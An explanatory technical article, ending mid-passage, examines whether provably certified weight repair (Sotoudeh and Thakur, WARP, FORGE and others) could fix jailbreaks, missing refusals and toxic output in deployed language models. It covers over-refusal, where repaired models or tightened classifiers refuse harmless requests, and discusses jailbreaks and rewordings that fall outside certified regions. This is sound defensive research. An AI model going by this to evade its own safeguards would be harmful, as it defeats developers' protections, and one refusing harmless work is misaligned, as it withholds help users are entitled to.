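# Whether guaranteed repair could fix safety failures of deployed language models

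## What it would mean to repair a language model with certainty

In June 2026, US officials were insisting that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give its Fable 5 model guardrails that nobody could bypass. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report this from press accounts and add that many AI security experts know of no technical fix that would achieve it.

Provable repair offers the kind of assurance those officials wanted, but so far for a much smaller set of inputs. It changes a neural network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the network does, so that a stated condition is mathematically certain to hold on stated inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, posed the problem for networks that recognize images or advise aircraft. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, extended it to models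 that write text, and say they were the first to do so. Whether the method could make a deployed chatbot safe depends on which conditions it guarantees and for which inputs.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given some text, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

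Within a round the text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, applies some simple non-linear functions and hands on the result. The list of numbers that represents the text so far at a given layer is the hidden state. The last step is plain multiplication. If *h* is the hidden state after the final layer, and *W* is a table with one row of weights for each token, the scores are

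ℓ = *Wh*

so a token's score, its logit, is the sum of the products of its row with *h*. The software then converts logits into probabilities. It can draw the next token at random according to those probabilities, or it can always take the token with the highest logit, a rule known as greedy decoding.

The choice between two tokens depends on the logit gap, which is the wanted token's logit minus its competitor's. If *w*₁ is the wanted token's row and *w*₂ is the competitor's, the gap is (*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *h*, and the wanted token scores higher when the gap is positive. Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Sorry" with the row (1, 0) and "Sure" with the row (1, 1). A dangerous request produces the hidden state *h* = (2, 1). "Sorry" scores 2 and "Sure" scores 3, so the gap is −1 and the model starts to comply. A real model's trained refusal comes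 about in the same way, through a series of such comparisons over a far larger vocabulary.

### Three kinds of safety failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. It can look harmless. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the jailbreak that alarmed officials was essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

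A missing refusal occurs when a model complies with a harmful request that uses no trick. For example, someone asks in plain words for an email that impersonates a bank and collects passwords, and the model writes it, perhaps because nothing in its training resembled the request closely enough. Many products add classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch the conversation and block harmful requests, but these also miss some, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tightening classifiers also leads them to flag more harmless requests, as the one Anthropic added that June did with coding requests. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and any repair that enforces refusals risks causing it.

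A language model can produce harmful text without an attacker or a harmful request. For example, a user mentions a person's gender in an innocent sentence, and the model continues it with abuse. Hsu and colleagues built FORGE for this case. The models they studied learned such associations from their training text but behave normally on most inputs. Only nine of the 42 prompts they collected for GPT-2, a small, older language model, needed a repair.

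For a guarantee, the most important difference between abusive continuations and jailbreaks is who chooses the inputs. Abusive continuations occur in ordinary use, so a good sample of that use shows fairly well where they occur. A jailbreaker chooses inputs deliberately and can keep trying new ones after the developer has patched the model.

### What a provable repair guarantees

Repair starts with a specification, which lists the inputs to be fixed and the condition that the output must meet on each. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of an image-recognition network that labels a photograph of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99 percent confidence. A specification would list that photograph and others like it, and require the correct label to score higher than all the others on each. In their notation, the repaired network *N′* must satisfy *A N′(x) ≤ b* for every listed input *x*, where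 *A* and *b* are numbers that encode the requirement for that input. The same form can also require an output to stay within a range, such as between −0.8 and −0.4.

A point repair carries a guarantee for a finite list of inputs, while a region repair covers every input in a defined set, which may be infinite. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a network that reads handwritten digits well until fog obscures them. Their method can guarantee the right answer on the whole continuous line of images from a clear digit to its foggy version, as the fog gradually increases. They also want an aircraft network never to advise a turn toward an attacker within a certain distance, whatever the exact positions. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) also provides a guarantee over whole faulty regions, but does so by adding correcting functions to the network's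 output.

Text does not blend as images do. There is no sentence halfway between two sentences, so a region has to be either a defined set of texts or a set of hidden states. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, an earlier paper by the FORGE team, took the second course for models that label text without writing any. Around the internal representation of each repaired input they draw a ball with the radius

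ε = gap / (2*L*)

where *L* bounds how much the gap can change for each unit of movement in that space. Inside the ball the label cannot flip. With a gap of 1 and *L* equal to 5, for instance, the radius is 0.1. The set of inputs on which a proof of this kind holds is the certified region. The difficulty is that nobody can read off from the radius which rewordings of a sentence land inside the ball; for any given rewording one has to run the model and measure.

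A certificate states, in a form that can be checked, what has been proved about the repaired model and under what assumptions. FORGE's main certificate, for the version of the method that edits the output table *W*, covers each repaired position in a reply. With the hidden state there held fixed, the logit of a chosen harmless token exceeds that of every listed toxic candidate by at least 0.1. The certificate's value depends largely on the hidden state being the one used in the proof and on the list containing the tokens that matter.

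A repair also needs a preservation set, the inputs on which it must leave the model's existing answer unchanged. In the toy model, changing the row for "Sorry" from (1, 0) to (1.6, 0) raises its score on the dangerous request to 3.2, and the model refuses. But a harmless request with the hidden state (4, 1), which used to get "Sure" by 5 to 4, now gets "Sorry" by 6.4 to 5. If the preservation set includes that request, this edit no longer qualifies. Changing the row to (0.5, 2.5) instead satisfies both requirements, because the model refuses the dangerous request by 3.5 to 3 and still answers the harmless one by 5 to 4.5. Both results are now certain. But if somebody rewords the dangerous request and its hidden state moves to (3.5, 1), "Sure" wins again by 4.5 to 4.25. The proof is still correct, because the specification did not include the reworded request.

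### Repair, verification and testing

Verification checks whether a network meets a condition on every input in some set. A successful verification produces either a proof that the condition holds or a counterexample, and it leaves the network unchanged. Repair starts with a network that violates the condition and searches for new weights that satisfy it. Testing runs the model on a sample of inputs and counts the failures.

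Most of what developers know about the safety of their models comes from testing. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic and outside groups, including government bodies, spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Such results are real but limited evidence. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for inputs drawn in the same way, and attackers choose theirs differently. Testing every input is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. The claim that nobody can bypass a safeguard covers all possible prompts, so establishing it would require a proof.

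For a short list of prompts, though, the contrast largely disappears. Under greedy decoding, on fixed software and hardware, a model should give the same reply to the same prompt each time, so one run shows how it responds to that prompt. After each edit, FORGE generates the whole reply again, scores its toxicity automatically, and keeps the edit only if the score has not risen by more than 0.02. Hsu and colleagues call this verification, but in the terms used here it is a test that is exhaustive for one prompt. An ordinary model fine-tuned, or trained further, on chosen examples can pass such a test too. In the WARP experiments, fine-tuning a full layer corrected every example in the repair set but did worst of the compared methods on unseen attacks.

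Proof that a point repair works on its listed prompts is worth little more than a clean test run on the same prompts. The mathematics does add a margin of known size and a conclusive search. When training fails to fix a fault, the developer cannot tell whether a different learning rate would have worked. The method of Sotoudeh and Thakur either returns a repair or establishes that no repair of the chosen layer, in the form of network they use, can meet the specification. When a repair must hold over a region with too many inputs to run one by one, only a proof can cover them all.

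### Five conditions for a guaranteed fix

The case for using provable repair on deployed language models depends on five claims, and a guarantee of safety needs all of them. If one fails, the repair may still be useful, but it no longer guarantees what people wanted. The claims are also in tension, because each input added to the certified region further constrains the same weights, which makes a solution harder to find and leaves less freedom to protect the model's other behavior.

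1. The failure can be written as a checkable condition. "Do not help with a cyberattack" is not an inequality between logits. Hsu and colleagues had an automatic scorer rate whole passages for toxicity, and then translated its verdicts into comparisons between individual tokens. Their proof concerns the tokens, and its bearing on abuse as a reader would recognize it rests on the scorer and on the translation. "Writing a safety failure as a condition a solver can check" examines how far this can go for refusals and jailbreaks.

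2. Weights that satisfy the condition can be computed for a model of useful size. The image network in Sotoudeh and Thakur's squirrel example has 727,626 weights. The largest models in the FORGE experiments have about three billion, and the team repaired them on a single graphics processor, but the version with exact certificates altered only the output table. "How a provable repair is computed" explains where the difficulty lies, and "Certified repairs tried on language models so far" covers what researchers have managed.

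3. The certified region contains the inputs that matter. FORGE's guarantees cover the samples that took part in the repair, and Hsu and colleagues name the extension to unseen inputs with the same defect as future work. For abusive continuations a partial region may already remove much of the harm. Against a person who is looking for the gap it may remove very little, which is the subject of "The objection that attackers move outside the certified region". "Guarantees that cover more than known prompts" turns to attempts to widen the region.

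4. The rest of the model's behavior survives. The preservation set in FORGE consists of 50 neutral prompts, on subjects such as weather and geography, together with positions that the method has already repaired. A deployed model handles an enormous range of other requests, and for those the evidence that a repair has done no damage comes from tests. "Certified repairs tried on language models so far" gives the measured side effects, and "Patching by fine-tuning and steering" sets them beside those of methods that carry no proof. Steering means altering a model's hidden states while it runs.

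5. The certificate still holds in the running system. A proof about weights, fixed hidden states and greedy decoding applies to a product only where the product matches those assumptions. Many services draw tokens at random, so a token with a slightly lower logit will sometimes come out anyway. A developer may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or place standing instructions ahead of the user's text, and either change alters the hidden states. Some systems hand over to another model altogether: when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the software sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, whose weights a repair of Fable 5 would not have touched. "Whether the certificate holds in the running system" takes up these mismatches.

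## How a provable repair is computed

Repair is easiest in a network's last layer because the output is linear in that layer's weights. The scores are ℓ = *Wh*, and the hidden state *h* comes entirely from earlier layers, so changing the weights *W* doesn't affect it. Each score is therefore a sum of weights times fixed numbers. Doubling a change to a weight doubles its effect on the score, and the effects of several changes add up.

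That turns repair into a standard optimization problem. The requirement that a refusal token score at least 0.1 higher than a compliance token on a given prompt becomes one linear inequality, in which the unknowns are the changes to the weights. Each additional prompt or competing token adds another inequality. The solver finds the smallest changes that satisfy every inequality. If size is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, or by the largest single change, the problem is a linear program, which is the form Sotoudeh and Thakur use. If size is measured by the sum of the squared changes, the problem is a quadratic program, and mature commercial solvers handle both kinds.

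### An example with two numbers

In a toy model whose hidden state has two numbers, the output row for "refuse" is (0.5, 0.2) and the row for "comply" is (0.8, 0.4). A jailbreak produces the hidden state *h* = (1, 2), so "refuse" scores 0.9, "comply" scores 1.6, and the logit gap for refusing is −0.7. The gap equals *d* · *h*, where *d* = (−0.3, −0.2) is the "refuse" row minus the "comply" row.

The specification requires a gap of at least 0.1, so the repair must add 0.8 to the current gap. The least-squares solution moves the rows along *h*, because a step in that direction raises the gap most for its size. Adding *t*(1, 2) to the "refuse" row and subtracting it from the "comply" row raises the gap by 2*t*(1² + 2²) = 10*t*, so *t* = 0.08. The "refuse" row gains (0.08, 0.16) and the "comply" row loses the same amount. The "refuse" score is now 1.3 and the "comply" score is 1.2, so the model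 refuses.

The repair does nothing to a second jailbreak with the hidden state (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2). The edit acts only on directions in the hidden state, even though a person might see the two jailbreaks as the same trick in different words. A harmless prompt has the state (1, 1.5), which points almost the same way as the repaired jailbreak's state, and the model now refuses it.

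The developer can protect the harmless prompt by adding a second inequality, which requires the model to answer that prompt by a margin of 0.1. The solver then returns rows whose difference is *d* = (−0.7, 0.4). Each row has to move about twice as far as before, and the model does much worse on the second jailbreak, which neither inequality covers.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Gap before repair | Gap after first repair | Gap with harmless prompt protected |
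|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak | (1, 2) | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second jailbreak | (2, −1) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Harmless prompt | (1, 1.5) | −0.6 | 0.04 | −0.1 |

Now suppose the developer adds the second jailbreak to the specification as well. No solution exists, and the reason fits on one line:

(1, 1.5) = 0.8 × (1, 2) + 0.1 × (2, −1)

For any choice of rows, the harmless prompt's gap equals 0.8 times the first jailbreak's gap plus 0.1 times the second's. If both jailbreaks have gaps of at least 0.1, the harmless prompt has a gap of at least 0.09, so the model refuses it too.

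A solver can also prove that no repair exists. By Farkas's lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no common solution, some weighted combination of them produces a contradiction. The solver therefore ends with either a repair or a proof that there is none, unless it runs out of time or memory first.

Real hidden states contain far more numbers, 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, which gives the solver many more ways to fit the prompts. If none of the listed prompts' hidden states is a weighted sum of the others, then for any set of gaps, some choice of rows will produce it. The solver would find a repair just as readily if the labels "harmful" and "harmless" were assigned at random. So finding a repair for a few dozen prompts is weak evidence that the model has any internal representation of harm that the repair could use.

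### Reaching the earlier layers

A repair of the last layer can only reweigh the information that reaches it. Changing an earlier layer is harder because of the non-linear functions between layers. A common one, ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. Changing an early weight alters how much the units pass on and can also switch units on or off. With 100 units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Repairing even a single layer exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier method, which tackled the problem directly, could fix only three inputs of a small aircraft network after running for days.

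Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the search by running two copies of the network side by side. The activation copy keeps the original weights and only determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output with those on-off settings, and the repair changes only the value copy. On an input *x* the repaired output is then exactly

*N′*(*x*) = *N*(*x*) + *J*Δ

where Δ lists the changes to one layer's weights and *J* holds the sensitivity of the output to each of them. In an ordinary network this formula is an approximation that works for tiny changes. With the switches frozen it holds for changes of any size, so the requirements become linear inequalities again and the solver can work on any single layer. For smooth activation functions the method replaces the curve by its tangent at the original value, and point repair goes through as before.

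The researchers tested this method on SqueezeNet, the network that mislabeled the squirrel as a sea lion, using 752 photographs. The network had labeled 18.6 percent of them correctly. Of the ten layers tried, the solver found a repair in seven, proved that none existed in two, and timed out on one. The least damaging repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the network until all 752 photographs were labeled correctly lowered it by at least 13.4 points.

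The proof that a layer has no repair applies only to networks with frozen switches. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample for ordinary networks. Three evenly spaced inputs lie on a stretch where the network's graph is a straight line, and the specification requires an output of at most 0.4 on the first, at least 0.5 on the second and at most 0.5 on the third. No straight line can meet all three requirements, but a repair to an ordinary network can do so by moving a bend in the graph to somewhere between the three inputs. The paper's method finds such a repair.

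### From points to regions

Frozen switches also make region repair possible. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces. Within each piece the same units stay on, so the output is linear in the input. A linear function on a line segment reaches its extreme values at the two ends, and on a flat-sided shape in more dimensions it reaches them at the corners. So if the output satisfies the condition at the corners, it also satisfies it everywhere between them.

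Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network with one input, whose output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The graph bends only at 1 in that range, so constraining the output at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough to cover the whole range. Changing a single weight by −0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at those points. The bend stays at 1 because only the activation copy determines its position, and the repair doesn't change that copy.

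Their larger test used a digit reader with 88,010 weights and 784 input pixels. They repaired 100 lines from clear to foggy digits, which reduced to 16,024 corner points. On foggy digits outside the repair set, accuracy rose from 19.5 percent to 62.4 or 65.5 percent, depending on which layer they repaired, while accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4 or 5.9 points. The better of two fine-tuning runs reached 79.5 percent on the foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clear ones, while the other lost 31.4 points on clear ones. The proof guaranteed correct results on the 100 lines but gave no advantage elsewhere over fine-tuning with well-chosen settings.

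A line covers very little of a network's input space. The aircraft network in their experiments has 13,350 weights and takes only five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, yet the method could cover only two-dimensional slices of that five-dimensional space. The safety property allowed either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express "or", so they had to pick one of the two for each corner in advance.

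Tao and colleagues removed both the restriction to slices and the second copy of the network. Their method adds inequalities that keep each unit either on at every corner of the region or off at every corner. If the region crosses a bend, the method first adjusts the weights until the whole region fits inside one linear piece, then repairs the corners. For the aircraft network, they divided the full range of valid inputs into 27,600 five-dimensional pieces. After 102 seconds, they had a network that provably meets all five of its safety properties on every valid input, so an attacker cannot find one that violates them. They could cover the full range because the network has only five inputs.

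Each extra dimension doubles the number of corners of a box. When Tao and colleagues let 16 pixels of a digit image vary independently, the box had 65,536 corners and the repair took 13,193 seconds. A box over all 784 pixels would have about 10²³⁶ corners.

Point repair has no such problem, and the same method handled much larger networks. It corrected 50 photographs each in ResNet152 (60.2 million weights) and VGG19 (143.7 million), taking about an hour per network and lowering accuracy by 1.33 and 0.72 points. It worked less well with GELU, the activation function in GPT-3 and BERT, which curves smoothly instead of switching sharply on and off. Repairing 100 foggy digits in a small GELU network lowered accuracy on clear digits by 42.21 points, compared with 1.28 points in a ReLU network of the same shape. This is probably because the method needs straight pieces, so it has to push units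 away from the curved middle of the function.

Their paper compares weight repair with a lookup table that stores the 100 faulty images with the right answers and overrides the network whenever one of them appears. The table took less than a second to build, met the specification in full and did not reduce accuracy on clear digits. But it fixed no other foggy images, whereas repairing the weights of the same three networks raised accuracy on unlisted foggy images by 19 to 32 points. A guarantee on a finite list is therefore easy to obtain. The reason to change weights is the improvement on inputs outside the list, and no proof covers that improvement.

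Tao and colleagues also tested the correcting functions from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair*. These generalized no better than the lookup table, and repairing 500 regions enlarged one network from 150,210 weights to 318 million. Although the title calls the repair sound and complete, Tao and colleagues found cases where two requirements conflict inside one linear piece and the software returns a wrong network without warning.

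### Back to the last layer, for transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on others. Vision transformers apply the same design to images by cutting them into patches. According to Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, earlier repair methods that keep a network's architecture cannot edit the layers that contain attention. Their own method therefore edits only the network's last layer. The hidden state that reaches this layer is a fixed list of numbers for a given image, however complicated the computation that produced it, so the linear program from the toy model applies.

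The program can become too large to solve. The repaired networks choose among 1,000 labels, and one of them, ViT-B/16, has a hidden state with 768 entries. Repairing it on 700 images involves about 769,000 unknown weights and 700,000 inequalities. This took 28,115 seconds, and with more images the solver ran out of memory. Nawas and colleagues reduce the program by changing only the rows of weights for labels that occur in the repair set, 14 in this case. The other labels keep their old scores, so each image needs only one inequality to cover them all, which requires the right label to score higher than the highest of those old scores. The program then has fewer than 11,000 unknowns and about as many inequalities, and the repair takes 261 seconds. In a language model, tokens take the place of labels, so the same method could make a wanted token score higher than every token whose weights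 the repair leaves unchanged. FORGE's certificate instead lists each competing token individually.

The largest test repaired ViT-L/32, a network of roughly 300 million weights, on 10,000 images in 52 minutes. Accuracy fell by 0.02 points on ordinary photographs and rose by 31.69 points on bad-weather photographs of the same 20 classes that were outside the repair set. The same procedure did worse on other architectures. With a repair set of 2,000 images, ResNet152 lost 11.28 points, compared with 0.01 for ViT-L/32. Nawas and colleagues leave explaining this difference and testing the method on language to future work. The small side effects in ViT-L/32 are encouraging for language models, which are also transformers, but they were observed in certain image networks and the mathematics of the repair does not guarantee them.

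### Training first and proving afterwards

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, argue that forcing every correction into the last few layers distorts how the network classifies everything else. Their method, ProRepair, changes the early layers instead, which means it cannot use the linear program. To repair a faulty input, ProRepair starts from the internal features that the early layers produce for it and searches nearby for a small box in which the remaining layers provably give the right answer. Ordinary training then adjusts the early layers until the input's features fall inside the box.

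Region repair repeats point repair. The software computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output over the region, uses them to find the input that seems to violate the condition most, and repairs that input as a point. Then a verifier tries to prove the condition for the region. If the proof fails, the software splits the region in two along the input dimension that matters most and starts again, up to 10,000 pieces.

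Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 aircraft networks, each with five inputs, that failed to advise "clear of conflict" in some cases where the other aircraft was distant and much slower. ProRepair fixed all 36, in 4.4 seconds on average. The best earlier method, by Tao and colleagues, fixed eight. That comparison may understate what the earlier method can do, because Ma and colleagues ran it with the input space cut into somewhat more than 500 pieces. Tao and colleagues had used 27,600 pieces to repair one of the networks that Ma and colleagues list as a failure, and that repair covered the network's whole input space.

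ProRepair's advantage is clearer when more inputs can vary. On a classifier of small color photographs, the older method stopped working beyond nine varying inputs, while ProRepair succeeded in all 50 trials with 20 and in 41 of 50 with 160. It succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, but each pixel could change by only 0.001, compared with 0.1 in the trials with fewer varying pixels.

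ProRepair loses the ability to prove that no repair exists. When it fails, a repair may still exist, and the verifier may even be the cause of the failure. With a cruder verifier, the 41 successes at 160 inputs fell to zero. Ma and colleagues say that verifiers of this type can handle up to around 100,000 neurons. The smallest GPT-2 has about 37,000 in its feed-forward layers and evaluates them again for each token, so a three-token prompt already exceeds that limit.

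### Why attention makes region repair hard

In attention, the model computes a relevance score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers derived from one by numbers derived from the other. It converts the scores into proportions, using exponentials and a division, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. These steps give definite numbers for a single fixed prompt, but over a region of inputs the multiplied numbers vary together, so the output curves everywhere instead of breaking into flat pieces.

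Checking corners then no longer proves that a requirement holds between them. For example, the product *x*(1 − *x*), with *x* between 0 and 1, equals 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle, so a requirement to stay below 0.1 holds at every corner but fails in between. A verifier can still bound the product by bounding each factor. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the product is at most 1, which is four times the true maximum. Cutting the range in half lowers the bound to 0.5, and further cuts bring it closer to 0.25. However, the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and a language model has a dozen or more attention layers, each of which passes its loose bounds on to the next. Nawas and colleagues note that tools exist to compute such bounds for transformers, but none of the experiments described here used them to repair a region.

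One way around the difficulty is to define the region inside the model, past the attention layers, much as WARP draws its balls around internal representations. In the toy model only a multiplication then separates the region from the output, and the gap stays positive for every hidden state within a distance of

gap / |*d*|

from the repaired one, where |*d*| is the length of *d*. After the first repair this radius is 0.1 / 0.184, or 0.54. The harmless prompt lies 0.5 away, inside the ball, so the model was bound to refuse it. Protecting that prompt lengthens *d* to 0.81 and shrinks the radius to 0.12. The developer can write a larger radius into the specification, but no repair can certify refusal as far as 0.5 from the jailbreak while the model still answers a harmless prompt at that distance.

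## Certified repairs tried on language models so far

Most certified repairs of text models cover finite lists of inputs, but *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) applies a method called PREPARED to regions around whole sentences. PREPARED writes upper and lower bounds on the network's output as linear inequalities in the new weights, rather than checking the corners of each region. A linear program then finds weights whose bounds meet the required condition.

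Tao and Thakur tried certified repair on a 12-layer BERT transformer trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They repaired it on 66 regions, each containing every input whose numerical encoding differed from a given sentence's by at most 0.0001 in each entry. After the repair, the network provably gave the right label throughout all 66 regions, and its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 84.07 to 83.52 percent.

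Sixty of those 66 regions already had a proof before the repair, so the edit added six. The verifier could handle only those 66 sentences at that radius, and 26 at five times the radius. A change of one ten-thousandth is almost certainly too small to turn one word into another, so each region probably contains no sentence except the one at its center.

### WARP: repairing models that label text

WARP, which Hsu and colleagues published in April 2026, starts from attacks that change the words of a sentence. An attacker misspells a word or swaps in a synonym, and the classifier changes its label even though a human reader sees the same meaning. The team collected such sentences for BERT and for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The tasks were judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The four repair sets each held between 47 and 108 sentences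 that the models got wrong. The preservation sets held 800 inputs for sentiment and 200 for the other task.

Repairing the last layer would provide too few values to adjust. These classifiers have two labels, so the last layer has two rows of 768 weights, and only the difference between the rows affects which label is chosen. A repair there would have only 768 independent values with which to satisfy more than 900 requirements in the sentiment task. WARP instead repairs the layer before, which has 589,824 weights, though it restricts each step to a small family of changes with 3,072 unknowns.

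A non-linear function follows that layer, so the logit gap no longer changes in proportion to the weights. WARP replaces the curve by its tangent, solves the resulting problem, draws a new tangent at the new weights and repeats. In each round the solver minimizes

(ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ

where β lists the changes to the weights and each ξᵢ is a shortfall of zero or more on one repaired input. The constraints are

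- gap now + predicted change + ξᵢ ≥ 1.0, for each input to repair
- gap now + predicted change ≥ 0.3, for each input to preserve

The team set ρ to 2 and λ to 50, which lets the solver temporarily miss a repair target but penalizes the miss heavily.

WARP repeats its repair step because each step approximates a curve with a straight line and can miss the target. Suppose the output is tanh(*w*), which flattens as *w* grows, and the target is 0.8. The tangent at *w* = 0 has slope 1, so the first step sets *w* to 0.8, but tanh(0.8) is only 0.664. The second step brings the output to 0.779 and the third to 0.799. On the real models, WARP needed four to six rounds and took at most 77 seconds.

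### What WARP's certificates guarantee

The theorem about repaired inputs states that if the procedure finishes before its limit of 300 rounds, every repaired input has a gap of at least 1.0. This is true because the procedure finishes early only after checking that every gap is at least 1.0, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether a repair will succeed. In one trial, with the family of allowed changes cut to its smallest size, the solver found no solution for BERT on the sentence-pair task, and the model's accuracy on ordinary text dropped to 1.2 percent. With the standard settings, the procedure finished and all 310 repaired inputs passed the check.

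For the preservation set, the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.3, but the proof treats a linear approximation as exact. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and checked the finished models directly. In the sentiment task, two of DistilBERT's 800 preserved inputs and 14 of BERT's had gaps slightly below 0.3, though all of them kept the right label.

WARP's only guarantee for inputs outside the list is the certified radius, a distance between hidden states (768 numbers each) rather than a number of changed letters or words. On the sentiment task, the median radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT, whose repaired layer can magnify a small change much more.

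Hsu and colleagues took 1,207 attack sentences not used in DistilBERT's repair and measured how far each lay from the nearest repaired sentence. The median distance was 36.9 times the certified radius, and only five sentences lay within 20 times. The repaired model labeled those five correctly, but its accuracy fell steadily with distance, to 46.8 percent for the 111 sentences more than 50 radii away. The repair clearly helped on sentences it had not used, but its guarantee covered almost none of that improvement.

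The team argues that the true safe region is much larger than the certified one. They moved each repaired hidden state in 1,000 random directions, at growing distances, and in DistilBERT the label typically first flipped at about 25 times the certified radius. This is a weak test, because in 768 dimensions nearly all random directions run almost parallel to the boundary between the labels. If the boundary were flat, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically cross it at eight or nine times its true distance, so a first flip at 25 radii would be consistent with a boundary about three radii away. In BERT the first flips came at 250 to 400 radii, so there the certified radius is probably far smaller than the true safe distance.

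### How the repaired classifiers performed

Hsu and colleagues compared WARP with two kinds of fine-tuning, both trained on the same repair and preservation sets. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. In this comparison, it had 3,072 trainable parameters, the same number as WARP. The table gives percent accuracy on unseen attacks, then on ordinary text.

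| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 22.3 / 98.2 | 56.7 / 97.5 | 50.2 / 93.6 | 69.0 / 91.4 |
| BERT, sentiment | 23.2 / 98.5 | 60.0 / 98.0 | 56.7 / 93.8 | 64.7 / 92.7 |
| DistilBERT, sentence pairs | 37.4 / 99.2 | 32.3 / 97.0 | 36.3 / 80.8 | 44.1 / 83.8 |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 39.3 / 99.0 | 40.6 / 99.0 | 40.1 / 87.4 | 47.9 / 86.2 |

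WARP did best on unseen attacks in all four cases. In the sentence-pair task, however, it scored 44.1 and 47.9 percent, which is worse than guessing randomly between the two labels. It also lost much more accuracy on ordinary text than LoRA did, up to 15 points.

The figures for ordinary text may understate the damage. Before the repair, WARP briefly fine-tunes the layer on eight examples so that later changes to its weights have more effect on the output. The team then built the test set for ordinary text from inputs that the fine-tuned model labeled correctly, which excluded any input that the fine-tuning had broken.

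Results for DistilBERT on sentiment show that the size of the preservation set controls how the repair trades one kind of accuracy for the other.

| Preserved inputs | Accuracy on unseen attacks | Accuracy on ordinary text | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 0.8% | 1.057 |
| 50 | 76.9% | 52.9% | 0.305 |
| 200 | 72.0% | 79.8% | 0.255 |
| 800 | 69.0% | 91.4% | 0.211 |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 95.8% | 0.138 |

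The top row is almost exactly what swapping the two labels would produce. Just before the repair, the model was right on 20.9 percent of the attacks, so swapping its answers would make it right on 79.1 percent, and wrong on all the ordinary text in the test. With nothing to preserve, the easiest way to correct 108 wrong answers was apparently to reverse nearly every answer. The repaired model is useless, even though it has the best score against attacks and the largest certified radius in the table. A certificate for the repaired inputs therefore means little unless the preservation set is large and varied enough to rule out such solutions. A chatbot would need a far more varied set than a classifier with two labels.

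### An earlier guarantee on generative models

Guaranteed edits had been applied to generative models before FORGE, but they did not concern what the models write. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, a method that changes a model's weights so that its explanations meet a stated condition. An explanation here is a calculation of how much each input word contributed to the model's answer. It multiplies each word's encoding by the sensitivity of the answer's logit to that encoding, averaged along a path from a blank input to the real one.

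Tao and Thakur repaired two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, using sentences whose sentiment the small models had misclassified but larger models from the same families had classified correctly. They scaled each word's contribution to the classification from 0 to 1, and required the contributions in each small model to match those in the larger one to within 0.05 for 100 sentences or 0.1 for 200. ProGrad met every constraint in nine to 32 minutes, while the best fine-tuned model met 67 percent of them. ProGrad's edits barely hurt accuracy on other sentences, and Qwen's accuracy rose by about two points.

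Linear programming can produce exact guarantees on models with more than a billion weights. But the constraint applies to the word contributions and does not require the answer to be right. It also places no limit on the model's free-form output.

### FORGE: repairing the text itself

Hsu and colleagues took that step with FORGE. When a language model writes something abusive, there is no single right reply for a repair to aim for, as there is a single right label for each input to a classifier. FORGE gets around this by finding one bad token in the reply to each prompt and collecting acceptable substitutes for it.

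1. The model writes a full reply by greedy decoding. An automatic scorer, Detoxify, rates the toxicity of the reply's first token, then of the first two together, and so on, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search stops at the earliest point where the score exceeds 0.1.

2. The last token before that point need not be the one to blame, since an insult may depend on a word that came earlier. FORGE deletes each of the last five tokens in turn and scores the text again. It selects the token whose removal lowers the score most.

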